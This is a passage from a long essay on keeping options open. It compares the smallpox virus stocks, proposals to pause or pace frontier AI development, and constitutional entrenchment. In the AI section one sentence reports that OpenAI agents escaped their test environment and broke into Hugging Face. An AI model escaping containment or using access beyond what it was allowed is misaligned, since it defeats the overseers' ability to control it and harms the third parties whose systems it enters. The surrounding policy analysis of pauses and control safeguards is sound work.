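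A version that changes the starting point fits the case better. Suppose the laboratories had destroyed their stocks on 30 June 1999, so that two governments would now have to recreate the virus to study it. WHO prohibits attempts to recreate it, and the Assembly seems unlikely to lift the ban for another antiviral drug. If members would not recreate the virus for this research, they may be willing to keep it partly because it already exists.

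Bostrom and Ord accept that people can prefer the present state without bias when the change itself has drawbacks. They note that few people doubt the metric system is better, but the cost of switching might still justify the United States in keeping its own units. Recreating the virus would be dangerous, and it would break a rule that discourages others from trying. Suppose, with invented figures, that the research has a value of 10 and the danger of holding the virus reduces this by 8, leaving a net value of 2. If the harm from recreating the virus were 5, a government could consistently keep the virus it has and refuse to recreate it. If the net value of holding it were 20, the government should also want to recreate it if it had none. The reply therefore works only if holding the virus is worth something, but less than the harm of recreating it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim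 that live virus is essential.

Another reply is that destroying the stocks gives up an option that would be hard to regain, while a refusal to recreate the virus can be reversed later. This can justify keeping stocks that are slightly more dangerous than useful, but only if someone expects to learn something that would make the stocks more useful.

If a power failure ruined the samples in one laboratory, the other could easily send replacements, without anyone having to recreate the virus. The government that had lost its stock would probably ask for them, while a country that wanted both stocks destroyed would think the accident had achieved half its goal. This suggests that the dispute has as much to do with interests as with bias. The vials found in 2014 offer a real but imperfect comparison. Scientists sequenced the six live samples, which included a previously unknown strain, and then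 destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses. Keeping the samples would not have required recreating the virus, but they would have added little to the research because two large collections already existed.

Risk can also justify leaving things as they are, but Bostrom and Ord argue that it does so only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. With smallpox, both options carry a small chance of a terrible result. The virus could escape from a laboratory that keeps it, or it could return from a forgotten vial after the official stocks were destroyed. In the second case, doctors could collect live virus from the first patients, so the actual loss from destroying the stocks would be the drugs and tests that researchers had not prepared beforehand. That loss has shrunk since 1999, because tecovirimat and brincidofovir now exist. The case for keeping the virus is therefore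 weaker than the Assembly's endorsement suggests, though this doesn't prove that governments are biased.

### Who gains when nobody decides

Since 2002, members have had to agree on a date before the laboratories destroy anything. The United States and Russia, which hold the stocks, have therefore been able to keep them by withholding agreement, without having to persuade other states. In 2011, they wanted to wait five years before setting a date, while CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* reported that several countries, mainly developing ones, pushed for immediate destruction. The compromise was to wait three years, during which the laboratories kept the virus. If the rule had been to destroy the stocks unless members agreed to keep them, the same disagreement would have ended in destruction, so neither rule is neutral in its effects. The Assembly also cannot force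 a government to comply, so even with a firm date, destruction would have depended on the two holders.

The reasons for waiting may have been neutral at first. In 1999, a state that wanted the virus destroyed could accept three more years of research by its own standards, since a drug might protect its people too. Later extensions offered such a state less. WHO's advisers noted that countries had not shared vaccines and drugs fairly during the mpox outbreak, and in 2024 member states asked for the benefits of variola research to be accessible to all. They were asking for less than destruction and taking the stocks for granted. By continuing to hold the virus, the two governments had shifted the argument from whether it should exist to how the benefits of research on it should be shared. Established AI firms might also gain this advantage from possession in a slowdown.

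Postponing the decision also relied on the Assembly still being able to make it later. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). In a letter that Senator Kaine's office (2026) published in March, 20 senators asked whether their government would still accept WHO's role in inspecting the American stock, and how the CDC would check that Russia was meeting its obligations. Inspections have continued so far. WHO's team visited VECTOR in November 2025 and Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026, and WHO (2026) reported no problems in Atlanta that needed immediate correction. But unless the United States rejoins, it will have no vote in the Assembly's 2029 review, even though it is one of the two governments that would have to carry out any decision to destroy the virus.

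## Proposals to pause or pace frontier AI: who would gain from a slowdown

Each postponement of the smallpox decision suited the two states that already held the virus. A handful of companies hold the strongest AI models, and since July 2026 many of their employees have asked governments to prepare a way of slowing development. Critics suspect that a slowdown would protect the companies' lead. That would depend on who has to slow down and who is allowed to end the slowdown.

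### From a pause to the ability to pause

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they refused, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The laboratories carried on, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that current systems are far more powerful than the original GPT-4.

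In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks today's models are different, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. As in the dam example, waiting helps only if the planner learns something. But his argument covers only technical research. Governments could have used 2023 to arrange outside inspection of laboratories and begin talks with China, since neither required better models. Amodei now wants both.

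On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warn that companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they do not call for a stop or a pause.

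They are asking for an option in the strict sense, a right to do something later without an obligation to do it. Suppose, with invented figures, that automated research has a 30 per cent chance of proving dangerous, in which case a slowdown would prevent a loss of 10. The slowdown itself causes a loss of 4 whenever it happens, so slowing down now has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1. If building the tools causes a loss of 0.5, building them now and using them only if the danger proves real has an expected value of 0.3 × (10 − 4) − 0.5 = 1.3. Someone can therefore consistently oppose a slowdown today and want the tools for a later one.

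The example assumes that people recognise the danger in time and that whoever holds the tools uses them only when they should. If the holder also imposes a slowdown in some share of the cases where there is no danger, each of these slowdowns wastes 4, and the tools are worth nothing once the share passes about 46 per cent. People who distrust governments more than they fear AI may expect the share to be higher than that.

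The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It has more than 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Under the statement, a lack of agreement would stop development, whereas under the July letter, development continues until governments agree to slow it. The rules for the smallpox stocks raised the same issue, since the default determines the outcome when nobody can agree.

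### Supporters and critics

On the first day 1,134 people signed the letter, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a count based on LinkedIn staff figures, which puts the signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, though OpenAI spoke of a need to slow down only "at some point in the future".

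The wording helped bring together people who disagree about how fast AI should advance. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said it was obviously good to ensure that the option exists, and Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether anyone would ever need to slow down. Another signatory at OpenAI promised to fight a permanent pause. The reasons for building the tools are therefore neutral among a wide range of views about the right pace.

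Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, identified a limit to this neutrality. He objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it implies that AI is a good thing that needs some extra care. Someone who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence has no use for a tool that only adjusts the speed of development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

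Others objected that the companies were asking for too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company should keep its own option to wait. The usual reply is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, as described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), in which each may prefer that all slow down but does better by racing whatever the others do. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back one product, but not that it could hold back for a year while its rivals advanced.

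President Trump vowed at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). His opposition matters more than most because the letter is addressed to his government. Still, his administration had already held companies back. That summer, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own, Fortune (2026) reports. Washington could therefore restrain companies one at a time, but the signatories want a way to slow all of them together, including those abroad.

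In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that the United States then seek an understanding with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he turned these ideas into principles for a law, including a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors.

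### Who would keep the lead

A company that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. With the November essay, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also said it would wait 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier for research into later models, except for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the postponement "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November.

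Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy for slowing down would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He means this as reassurance, but it also implies that the companies leading today would still lead afterwards. Such a strategy would also require competitors to agree on how fast to improve their products, which competition law ordinarily treats as collusion. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would therefore need government support.

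Whether a mandatory wait hurts the leading company can depend on which models it covers. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Suppose the leading company finishes a model on 1 January and its closest rival finishes an equally good one on 1 March. If both must wait 90 days, the leader can start using its model this way on 1 April and the rival on 30 May, so the leader stays two months ahead. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, the rival can start on 1 March because its model only matches the leader's, and the leader falls a month behind.

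Another question is whether China would gain from an American slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Following closely lets them copy proven techniques, train on the same kinds of data and learn from the answers of stronger models. If American companies held back their releases for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or even widen. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead more, though probably not eliminate it.

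This estimate weakens the common objection that a slowdown in one country hands the lead to another. It also means the United States could slow its own companies and remain ahead, which would suit Americans most. Amodei proposes combining domestic limits with export controls on chips and restrictions on China's remote access to data centres. This must look to Beijing like a request to slow down while the United States keeps the better equipment. Chinese critics have called the pacing campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

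Developers of open-weight models have a different complaint. They publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and modify it without permission. No company or government can withdraw that option from users, but for the same reason nobody can recall the model if it proves dangerous. An authority that wants to be able to slow AI down therefore has to act before publication. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter appeared days after the same laboratories had advocated openness.

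Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to the software developer Simon Willison. But it has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", which means training a model on large numbers of a stronger model's answers. Distillation is one way weaker developers catch up, so a crackdown would help the leading developers whether or not anyone slowed down.

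### Effects and motives

These reasons to expect some forms of slowdown to favour incumbents would hold even if every executive were sincere. Much of the public argument is about motives. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the blogger saanyaojha describes a familiar suspicion that Amodei's warnings must be meant to protect his market position, and rejects it because Amodei takes opposing arguments seriously and admits where he might be wrong. Neither the suspicion nor the reply helps a legislator predict what a law would do.

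Share prices are not much better evidence. Anthropic listed its shares in November. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they had fallen below the offer price of 83 dollars the week before the second essay, and rose about 8 per cent to 98.85 dollars in early trading after it. Investors may have expected the proposed rules to protect the company, or may have thought a cautious company less likely to suffer a disaster. One morning's trading is not enough to tell which.

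The strongest evidence against a purely self-serving motive is that Anthropic has followed some of its own proposals to its own disadvantage. It delayed a model by 14 days, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company is moving more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security. But a company can accept a short-term setback to win rules that help it later, and the 14-day delay is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic wants the law to impose on everyone.

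Companies would not be the only ones to lose from a general slowdown. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Patients in the same position during a slowdown would be harmed by the delay, as were the children who went without Golden Rice. Their only gain would be any reduction in the risk from AI, which they would share with the rest of the public.

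### Compliance costs and size thresholds

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that rules for frontier laboratories favour companies that can afford "armies of lawyers", because those companies help write the rules and then shut others out. He also asks who would control the officials with the power to halt AI development.

Amodei answers the first charge by saying that the law would cover only frontier companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary of the essay, these companies would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, submit to outside tests, and let evaluators work inside the company. Regulators could block a release or a training run if the risk was unacceptable. A start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model would have none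 of these duties.

An exemption for small developers protects them only while they stay small. A company that grows past the threshold has to pay the compliance costs, and a fixed cost takes a larger share of a new competitor's revenue than of an established company's. For example, a hypothetical cost of 50 million dollars a year would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earned 50 billion, and 10 per cent of the revenue of one that earned 500 million.

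California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, uses two thresholds to make the increase in regulation more gradual. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall only on those that also earn more than $500 million a year. A newcomer can therefore train a very large model before the heavier duties apply. But the revenue threshold also exempts a laboratory with billions in investment and no products yet, which could build a dangerous system as easily as a profitable company could. A legislature focused on protecting competition would set different thresholds from one focused on preventing disasters.

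A threshold written into law goes out of date as computers improve. Amodei proposes no figures and would rather have a qualified agency set capability thresholds, above which a company could not train or release a model without matching improvements in safety. This keeps the rules adaptable but gives the agency wide discretion, and the agency would have to learn what the thresholds mean from the companies that build the models. Le Pogam's worry about capture is more convincing here than for size thresholds, because a small rival can read a number in a statute but has little chance of influencing a technical negotiation.

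### Flexibility as an argument against regulation

Opponents of AI laws also say they want to keep options open. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed in 2024 that Congress create a "learning period" during which governments would not regulate AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that without it, legislators would lock in rules for a technology they did not yet understand, and companies would face fifty different sets of rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

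The reasoning is a version of the Arrow-Fisher-Henry model in which passing a law replaces building the dam. Although laws become hard to repeal once agencies have staff and companies have adapted to them, a legislature can amend a bad law more easily than it can regulate an industry that most hospitals and businesses depend on, and it cannot undo a catastrophe at all. The choice resembles the polluted lake more than the valley, because delay may cause the irreversible loss.

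A ten-year ban on state laws would also have limited what people could learn. If one state requires outside audits and another does not, legislators elsewhere can compare the results. Supporters defended the ban as a way to preserve flexibility, but it was itself a commitment. Companies could still have changed their products, but the residents of each state could not have changed the rules.

The dispute continued into 2026. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that Amodei opposes broad federal pre-emption, the replacement of state laws by national ones. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. That would keep states' options open, but it would also keep some of the variation between state laws that companies complain about. Following many states' rules would be harder for a small company than for Anthropic, so in this case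 a rule that keeps more options open for voters may favour incumbents.

### Keeping the ability to stop

A government that ran AI development itself would not have to coordinate competing companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should do this, but describes arrangements that would let its leaders "maintain optionality" and call off the race to AGI.

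Under her proposals, both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The project would continue past fixed checkpoints only if its staff made a positive case that the next stage was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or refuse new training runs. Staff would have to report a worrying capability well before it reached the level that required a halt, so that leaders had time to act. Separately, researchers would develop ways to verify an international agreement, possibly including controls built into AI chips, so that stopping did not have to mean losing to a rival.

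These arrangements address the weakness Tran found in the hospital committee, which could suspend its system on paper but not in practice. However, Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might take over so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, which would amount to a ban on competitors. The project would then keep its own choices open by removing everyone else's, and other countries and the public would depend on the board's judgement.

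A company can also withdraw a promise to pause without breaking it. Since 2023, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company was free to pause both before and after the change. But the pledge was most valuable in a close race, when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew it for that situation.

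The change widened Anthropic's options and narrowed other people's. The pledge had committed Anthropic to stop at a known point, so a regulator or a rival could plan around it. Now they can rely only on the company's judgement at the time. In November, Amodei wrote that if he and his colleagues came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He presents the company's other voluntary steps, including the 14-day wait, as experiments, not permanent commitments. That caution is reasonable for a company trying something new, but a rival cannot safely slow down on the basis of an experiment. Amodei concludes that self-regulation is not enough and that the law should require compliance.

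### How a pause can go wrong

After his timing models, Bostrom lists ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. He gives no probabilities, and some of the items support opposite conclusions. A pause that comes too early looks pointless, so people may refuse another when they need it. If officials ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, they may also dismiss later warnings.

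Several of Bostrom's items concern work moving elsewhere. It might go to less cooperative states or into secret programmes, and an exemption for national security could shift it from companies to the armed forces, where outsiders see less of it. Badly designed rules could fill safety teams' time with paperwork. Bostrom also warns of an overhang. If a pause stops the training of new models but not the improvement of chips and algorithms, developers can advance very suddenly when it ends. If these improvements tripled what a given budget can achieve each year, the first training run after a three-year pause would start with 27 times the earlier capacity for the same budget, and people would have had no experience of the models in between.

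He compares three kinds of pause, which differ in who imposes them and in what brings them to an end.

| Kind of pause | What ends it | Main weaknesses, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | Very short where competition is close |
| A government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Bureaucracy, a shift to military work, abuse of power, a pause that lasts too long |
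| States agree on a prohibition | The parties lift it, or the agreement collapses | A permanent ban, an oppressive enforcement system, cheating where enforcement is weak |

Bostrom finds the first kind relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and expires by itself. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest a larger version, in which the United States slows all its companies and uses up part of its six- or seven-month lead over China. That government moratorium would have a natural end, since pressure to resume would grow as Chinese companies came closer. But it would provide very little time if safety research needed years.

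A pause that every country enforces is hard to end because no competitor can catch up and force a decision. Bostrom describes how officials could then keep postponing the launch without ever choosing a permanent ban, like a swimmer who sincerely plans to swim but keeps deciding to get into the cold water a little later. Officials with consistent preferences could also postpone indefinitely. If those in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they personally gain by waiting a few more decades, and their successors will then be in the same position. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, except under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

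In the earlier example, suppose a needless slowdown could become a permanent ban, with a loss of 20 instead of 4. The tools would not be worth having if this happened in more than about 9 per cent of the cases where there was no danger. Casar, who wants a permanent ban, would not see that outcome as a failure. The same risk can therefore count against the tools for one person and in their favour for another, so the reasons for having them are less neutral than they seemed when the question was only whether to prepare.

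Enforcement creates a further danger. To verify a global pause, inspectors would have to know where the advanced chips are and what their owners are doing with them, and Bostrom fears that the system this requires could push the world towards totalitarian rule. The chip controls that Hastings-Woodhouse suggests for verification could also let a government monitor its critics' computing or shut it down. The July letter leaves open what the tools would be and who would control them. This made it easier for the signatories to agree, but it postponed the question most likely to divide people who fear AI from people who fear governments.

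Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close to being built, both governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres were idle. Each side would lose little relative to the other, and inspectors would need access to only a few sites. The two countries would still keep their lead, however, and countries without frontier laboratories would share the risk without a say in when training resumed.

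## Constitutions that cannot be amended and laws that expire

Bostrom's limited agreement between American and Chinese AI projects would bind both governments for a fixed period and then release them. People who write constitutions and laws also decide how long a rule should last. They can let any later majority change it, set a date for it to end, or put it beyond amendment. The goal of keeping options open seems to favour rules that are easy to undo, but the objection that some good futures need commitment is a reason to make rules harder to undo.

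### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson was the American minister to France, where the National Assembly was drafting a constitution. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce but do not own it. He concluded that no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law.

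Jefferson used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon to work out how long a law could rightly last. If the same number of people are born every year and die at the ages in the table, half the adults alive at any time will be dead 18 years and 8 months later. Jefferson rounded this to 19 years. After that, most of the people who were of age when the law passed have died, and he considered keeping it in force "an act of force and not of right". He applied the same limit to public debt. In his example, Louis XV borrows from Genoese lenders who receive nothing for 19 years and interest for ever afterwards, so one generation squanders the money and later ones pay for it. Jefferson hoped that banning such loans would also make wars harder to finance.

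His term does not give every adult a say. By his own figures, 10,675 people come of age each year in a society of 348,417 adults, so ten years after a law passes, well over a quarter of the adults had no part in making it.

Jefferson argued that being able to repeal a law is not as good as having it expire, because a majority cannot always get its way. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery corrupt legislatures. He concluded that a law of limited duration is easier to manage than one that somebody has to repeal. The smallpox stocks support his argument. Once the permission to keep the virus no longer had an end date, members had to agree to end it, and they never did.

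### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the idea was great but did not suit the course of human affairs. He thought a constitution that came up for renewal so often would lose the respect that age brings. Each renewal would create factions, and if the citizens failed to agree in time, the country would have no government at all.

Madison also rejected the premise about the earth. The living may have a title to land in its natural state, but they also inherit drained fields, roads and harbours, and if they enjoy these improvements, they owe something for them. Some debts, such as money borrowed to repel an invader, benefit people not yet born as well as the living. Others mainly benefit posterity, as he thought the existing debt of the United States might. Either kind may take more than 19 years to repay. Madison thought later generations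 should inherit such debts as long as they received at least as much as they had to pay.

Madison's most practical objection concerned ordinary laws, on which most property rights depend. If those laws lapsed on a known date, property would lose value as the date approached. Suppose draining a field costs a farmer 10 and adds 1 to the value of each later harvest. If the laws have 19 years left, she earns back almost twice what she spent. If they have only eight, she recovers her money only if the next assembly renews her title, so she may well decide not to drain the field. Madison expected this uncertainty to discourage steady work and favour the shrewdest people, who would know how to profit from it.

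Madison thought the only solution was tacit consent, meaning that people accept an established law unless they openly dissent. Without it, he argued, nobody born into a society would be bound by its majority on coming of age. But tacit consent works only for people who can dissent. Madison and Jefferson both held people in slavery, who had no vote and no safe way to object.

### How giving up an option can widen what is possible

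Madison's farmer needs assurance that a later assembly won't take her field. In a simpler case, an investor can turn 10 into 15. A ruler who is free to seize everything will want to do so once the 15 exists. The investor expects this and keeps the 10, so the ruler collects nothing. If the ruler is bound to a tax of 3, the investor invests and keeps 12, and the ruler collects 3. Both are better off because the ruler no longer has the option to seize everything.

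A central idea of the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of action. One of his examples is the legal "right" of corporations to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. A commitment is credible if other people have good reason to believe that its maker will keep it even when tempted to break it.

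In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even a well-meaning government can do worse by choosing the best policy at every moment. Suppose a society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, and the government announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. People know that once the houses stand, it will be best to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the defences. If the government had been bound to refuse, nobody would have built there and it would have avoided the cost. Patents pose the same problem, since a government is tempted to cancel them once the inventions exist, and inventors can foresee this.

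These results do not contradict Arrow, Fisher and Henry. The eventual value of their valley does not depend on what the planner remains free to do, so a rational planner cannot lose by having an extra option. But investors, inventors and house-builders respond to what the government might do later, so an option can do harm before anyone uses it. Heitzig and Potham's AI system makes binding promises for the same reason.

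Commitment isn't always necessary. If the investor would return every year, a ruler who seizes the 15 gains 12 once and loses 3 in every later year. A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades therefore has reason not to seize it, but one who expects to fall within three years does not.

A ruler can also commit to too much. Suppose the investor's factory might poison a lake, causing a loss of 20 to the ruler's people. If the ruler has promised never to interfere, the bargain is worth making only while the chance of poisoning is below 15 per cent. If the ruler has promised not to seize the factory but may close it after paying the investor 12, the bargain is worth making up to a chance of 20 per cent. The investor is equally safe under both promises, but the narrower one also lets the ruler act on new information.

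Citizens who all agree that a constitution should bind the ruler can still disagree about which tax cap to make permanent. The project creates a surplus of 5, so any tax below 5 leaves the investor with a gain. A cap of 1 gives most of the surplus to the investor, and a cap of 4 gives most of it to the public.

Something must also hold the ruler to the promise. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. The difficulty, according to Vermeule in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, is that the conditions that make a constitutional precaution necessary also give the people it targets a reason to ignore it, and perhaps nobody else has a reason to enforce it.

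One solution is to give power to the people who would lose if a commitment were broken. The economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the English Crown became a credible borrower after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament, where many of its creditors sat, gained control over taxes. The government's debt rose from about 1 million pounds in 1688 to nearly 17 million in 1697. Other historians are less sure about the cause, since Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that Britain paid high interest rates for decades afterwards. If North and Weingast are right, binding the Crown gave it more options by letting it borrow more. It spent the money mostly on war with France, and Jefferson wanted to limit loans to make such wars harder.

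### What Article 79(3) forbids

Germany's parliament can change most of the country's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, and has done so many times, according to Facts about Germany's *Inviolable*. But Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, rules out some amendments whatever the majority. Schmidt-Holtmann's University of Trier teaching handout, *D3 Fall 8 Ewigkeitsklausel*, quotes the clause in full. It prohibits amendments that affect the division of the federation into states (Länder), their participation in principle in legislation, or the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 establishes a democratic and social federal state bound by law.

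The Basic Law was a response to the Weimar Republic. In March 1933, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The act received the two-thirds majority needed for a constitutional change after the government kept the Communist deputies out of the chamber. The Weimar constitution had no provisions that such a majority could not change. According to the research service of the Bundestag, the eternity clause rests on the idea that a legislature amending the constitution gets its authority from that constitution, and so must preserve its foundations. In a 2009 case about the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the German Federal Constitutional Court said that the people have given their representatives no mandate to change the principles the clause protects.

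Vermeule's argument suggests that a determined dictator could ignore such a clause. But Hitler's government took care to obtain a law that looked valid, which made it easier for judges and civil servants to obey. A clause that made the Enabling Act plainly unlawful would at least have prevented them from citing its apparent validity as an excuse.

The clause protects principles rather than specific wording, so its effect depends on how judges interpret them. In 1970, the court upheld an amendment that let the government tap telephones without telling the people affected or letting them appeal to the courts, although three of the eight judges thought it violated the protected principles. Article 146 of the Basic Law lets the German people replace it with a constitution they freely adopt. In 2009, the court left open whether the protected principles would bind them even then.

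Parts of the protected list clearly keep other choices open. Regular elections let a country change its taxes, alliances or government every few years, and a majority that abolished them would make its other policies hard to reverse. The protection of the Länder is harder to defend on this ground. France is a democracy without federal states, and its voters can still change course. The Länder are in the clause partly because the western occupying powers insisted on a federal Germany in 1948, and many Germans wanted one as well. Germans who prefer a centralised democracy cannot lawfully create one by amendment.

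Parliament also may not extend the list by amending Article 79(3), according to the Bundestag's research service. If Germans later came to see another principle, such as climate protection, as equally fundamental, a two-thirds majority could add it to the Basic Law, but another such majority could remove it. Later generations therefore lack the power that the generation of 1949 had to make rules permanent.

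### Binding oneself and binding others

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, defends constitutional limits as a means of democracy. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, summarises his argument that individuals can't decide anything together until they settle on a procedure, and can't keep deciding if that procedure is constantly in dispute. Holmes also replies to Jefferson's complaint that the dead rule the living. He argues that if each generation is free to bind itself in any way it likes, one of them may sell its descendants into servitude, and that a constitution lets an earlier generation protect those descendants.

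In a 1985 passage reproduced by the blog Cafe Hayek (2017), the economist James Buchanan points out that people who oppose constitutional limits often want firm guarantees for democratic procedures, and are to that extent constitutionalists themselves.

The comparison with Ulysses comes largely from Jon Elster, who wrote about self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) but expressed doubts about applying it to constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Unlike Ulysses, the framers of a constitution mostly bind other people, such as their opponents and those not yet born. In Hungary, for example, the party Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 with just over half the vote. In 2011 it adopted a new constitution, under which Parliament can change the basic rules on pensions and public contributions only by a two-thirds majority. Fidesz already had such a majority, so the requirement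 did not restrain it.

Jeremy Waldron objects to comparing a constitution with Ulysses's orders to his crew. It makes sense to obey Ulysses's earlier orders because he is clear-headed when he gives them and deranged when he hears the Sirens. When a parliament today disagrees with a constitutional convention of two centuries ago, two sane groups of people hold different opinions, and Waldron sees no reason to treat the older group's opinion as the community's true will. He adds that a crew follows exact instructions, but judges have to interpret abstract principles, as the German court did with telephone tapping. If the worry is mass panic, a compulsory delay would let tempers cool and leave the majority in charge.

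A delay would protect against panic and preserve more options than a permanent ban. But it would have been little use in Germany in 1933, when the government was using the time to arrest its opponents.

Kis grants that Waldron has found real differences between a constitution and Ulysses, but argues that they do not make judicial review undemocratic. Members of an elected parliament are also a small group, may vote against the wishes of most citizens, and do not follow exact instructions. By the same reasoning, representative government, which Waldron defends, would be undemocratic too. Kis suggests a different basis for commitment, which is that even calm people who disagree in good faith have reason to entrench the procedure most likely to produce correct decisions.

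This answers the charge that constitutional limits insult later majorities by treating them as mad. But it requires a standard for judging which decisions are correct, and people who disagree about justice do not share one. Waldron distinguishes a rule about how to decide, under which any result is valid, from a rule that excludes certain results. On Kis's account, a community chooses its procedure partly for the results the procedure is likely to exclude, so even procedural rules aren't neutral in their effects.

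### Two entrenchments over slavery

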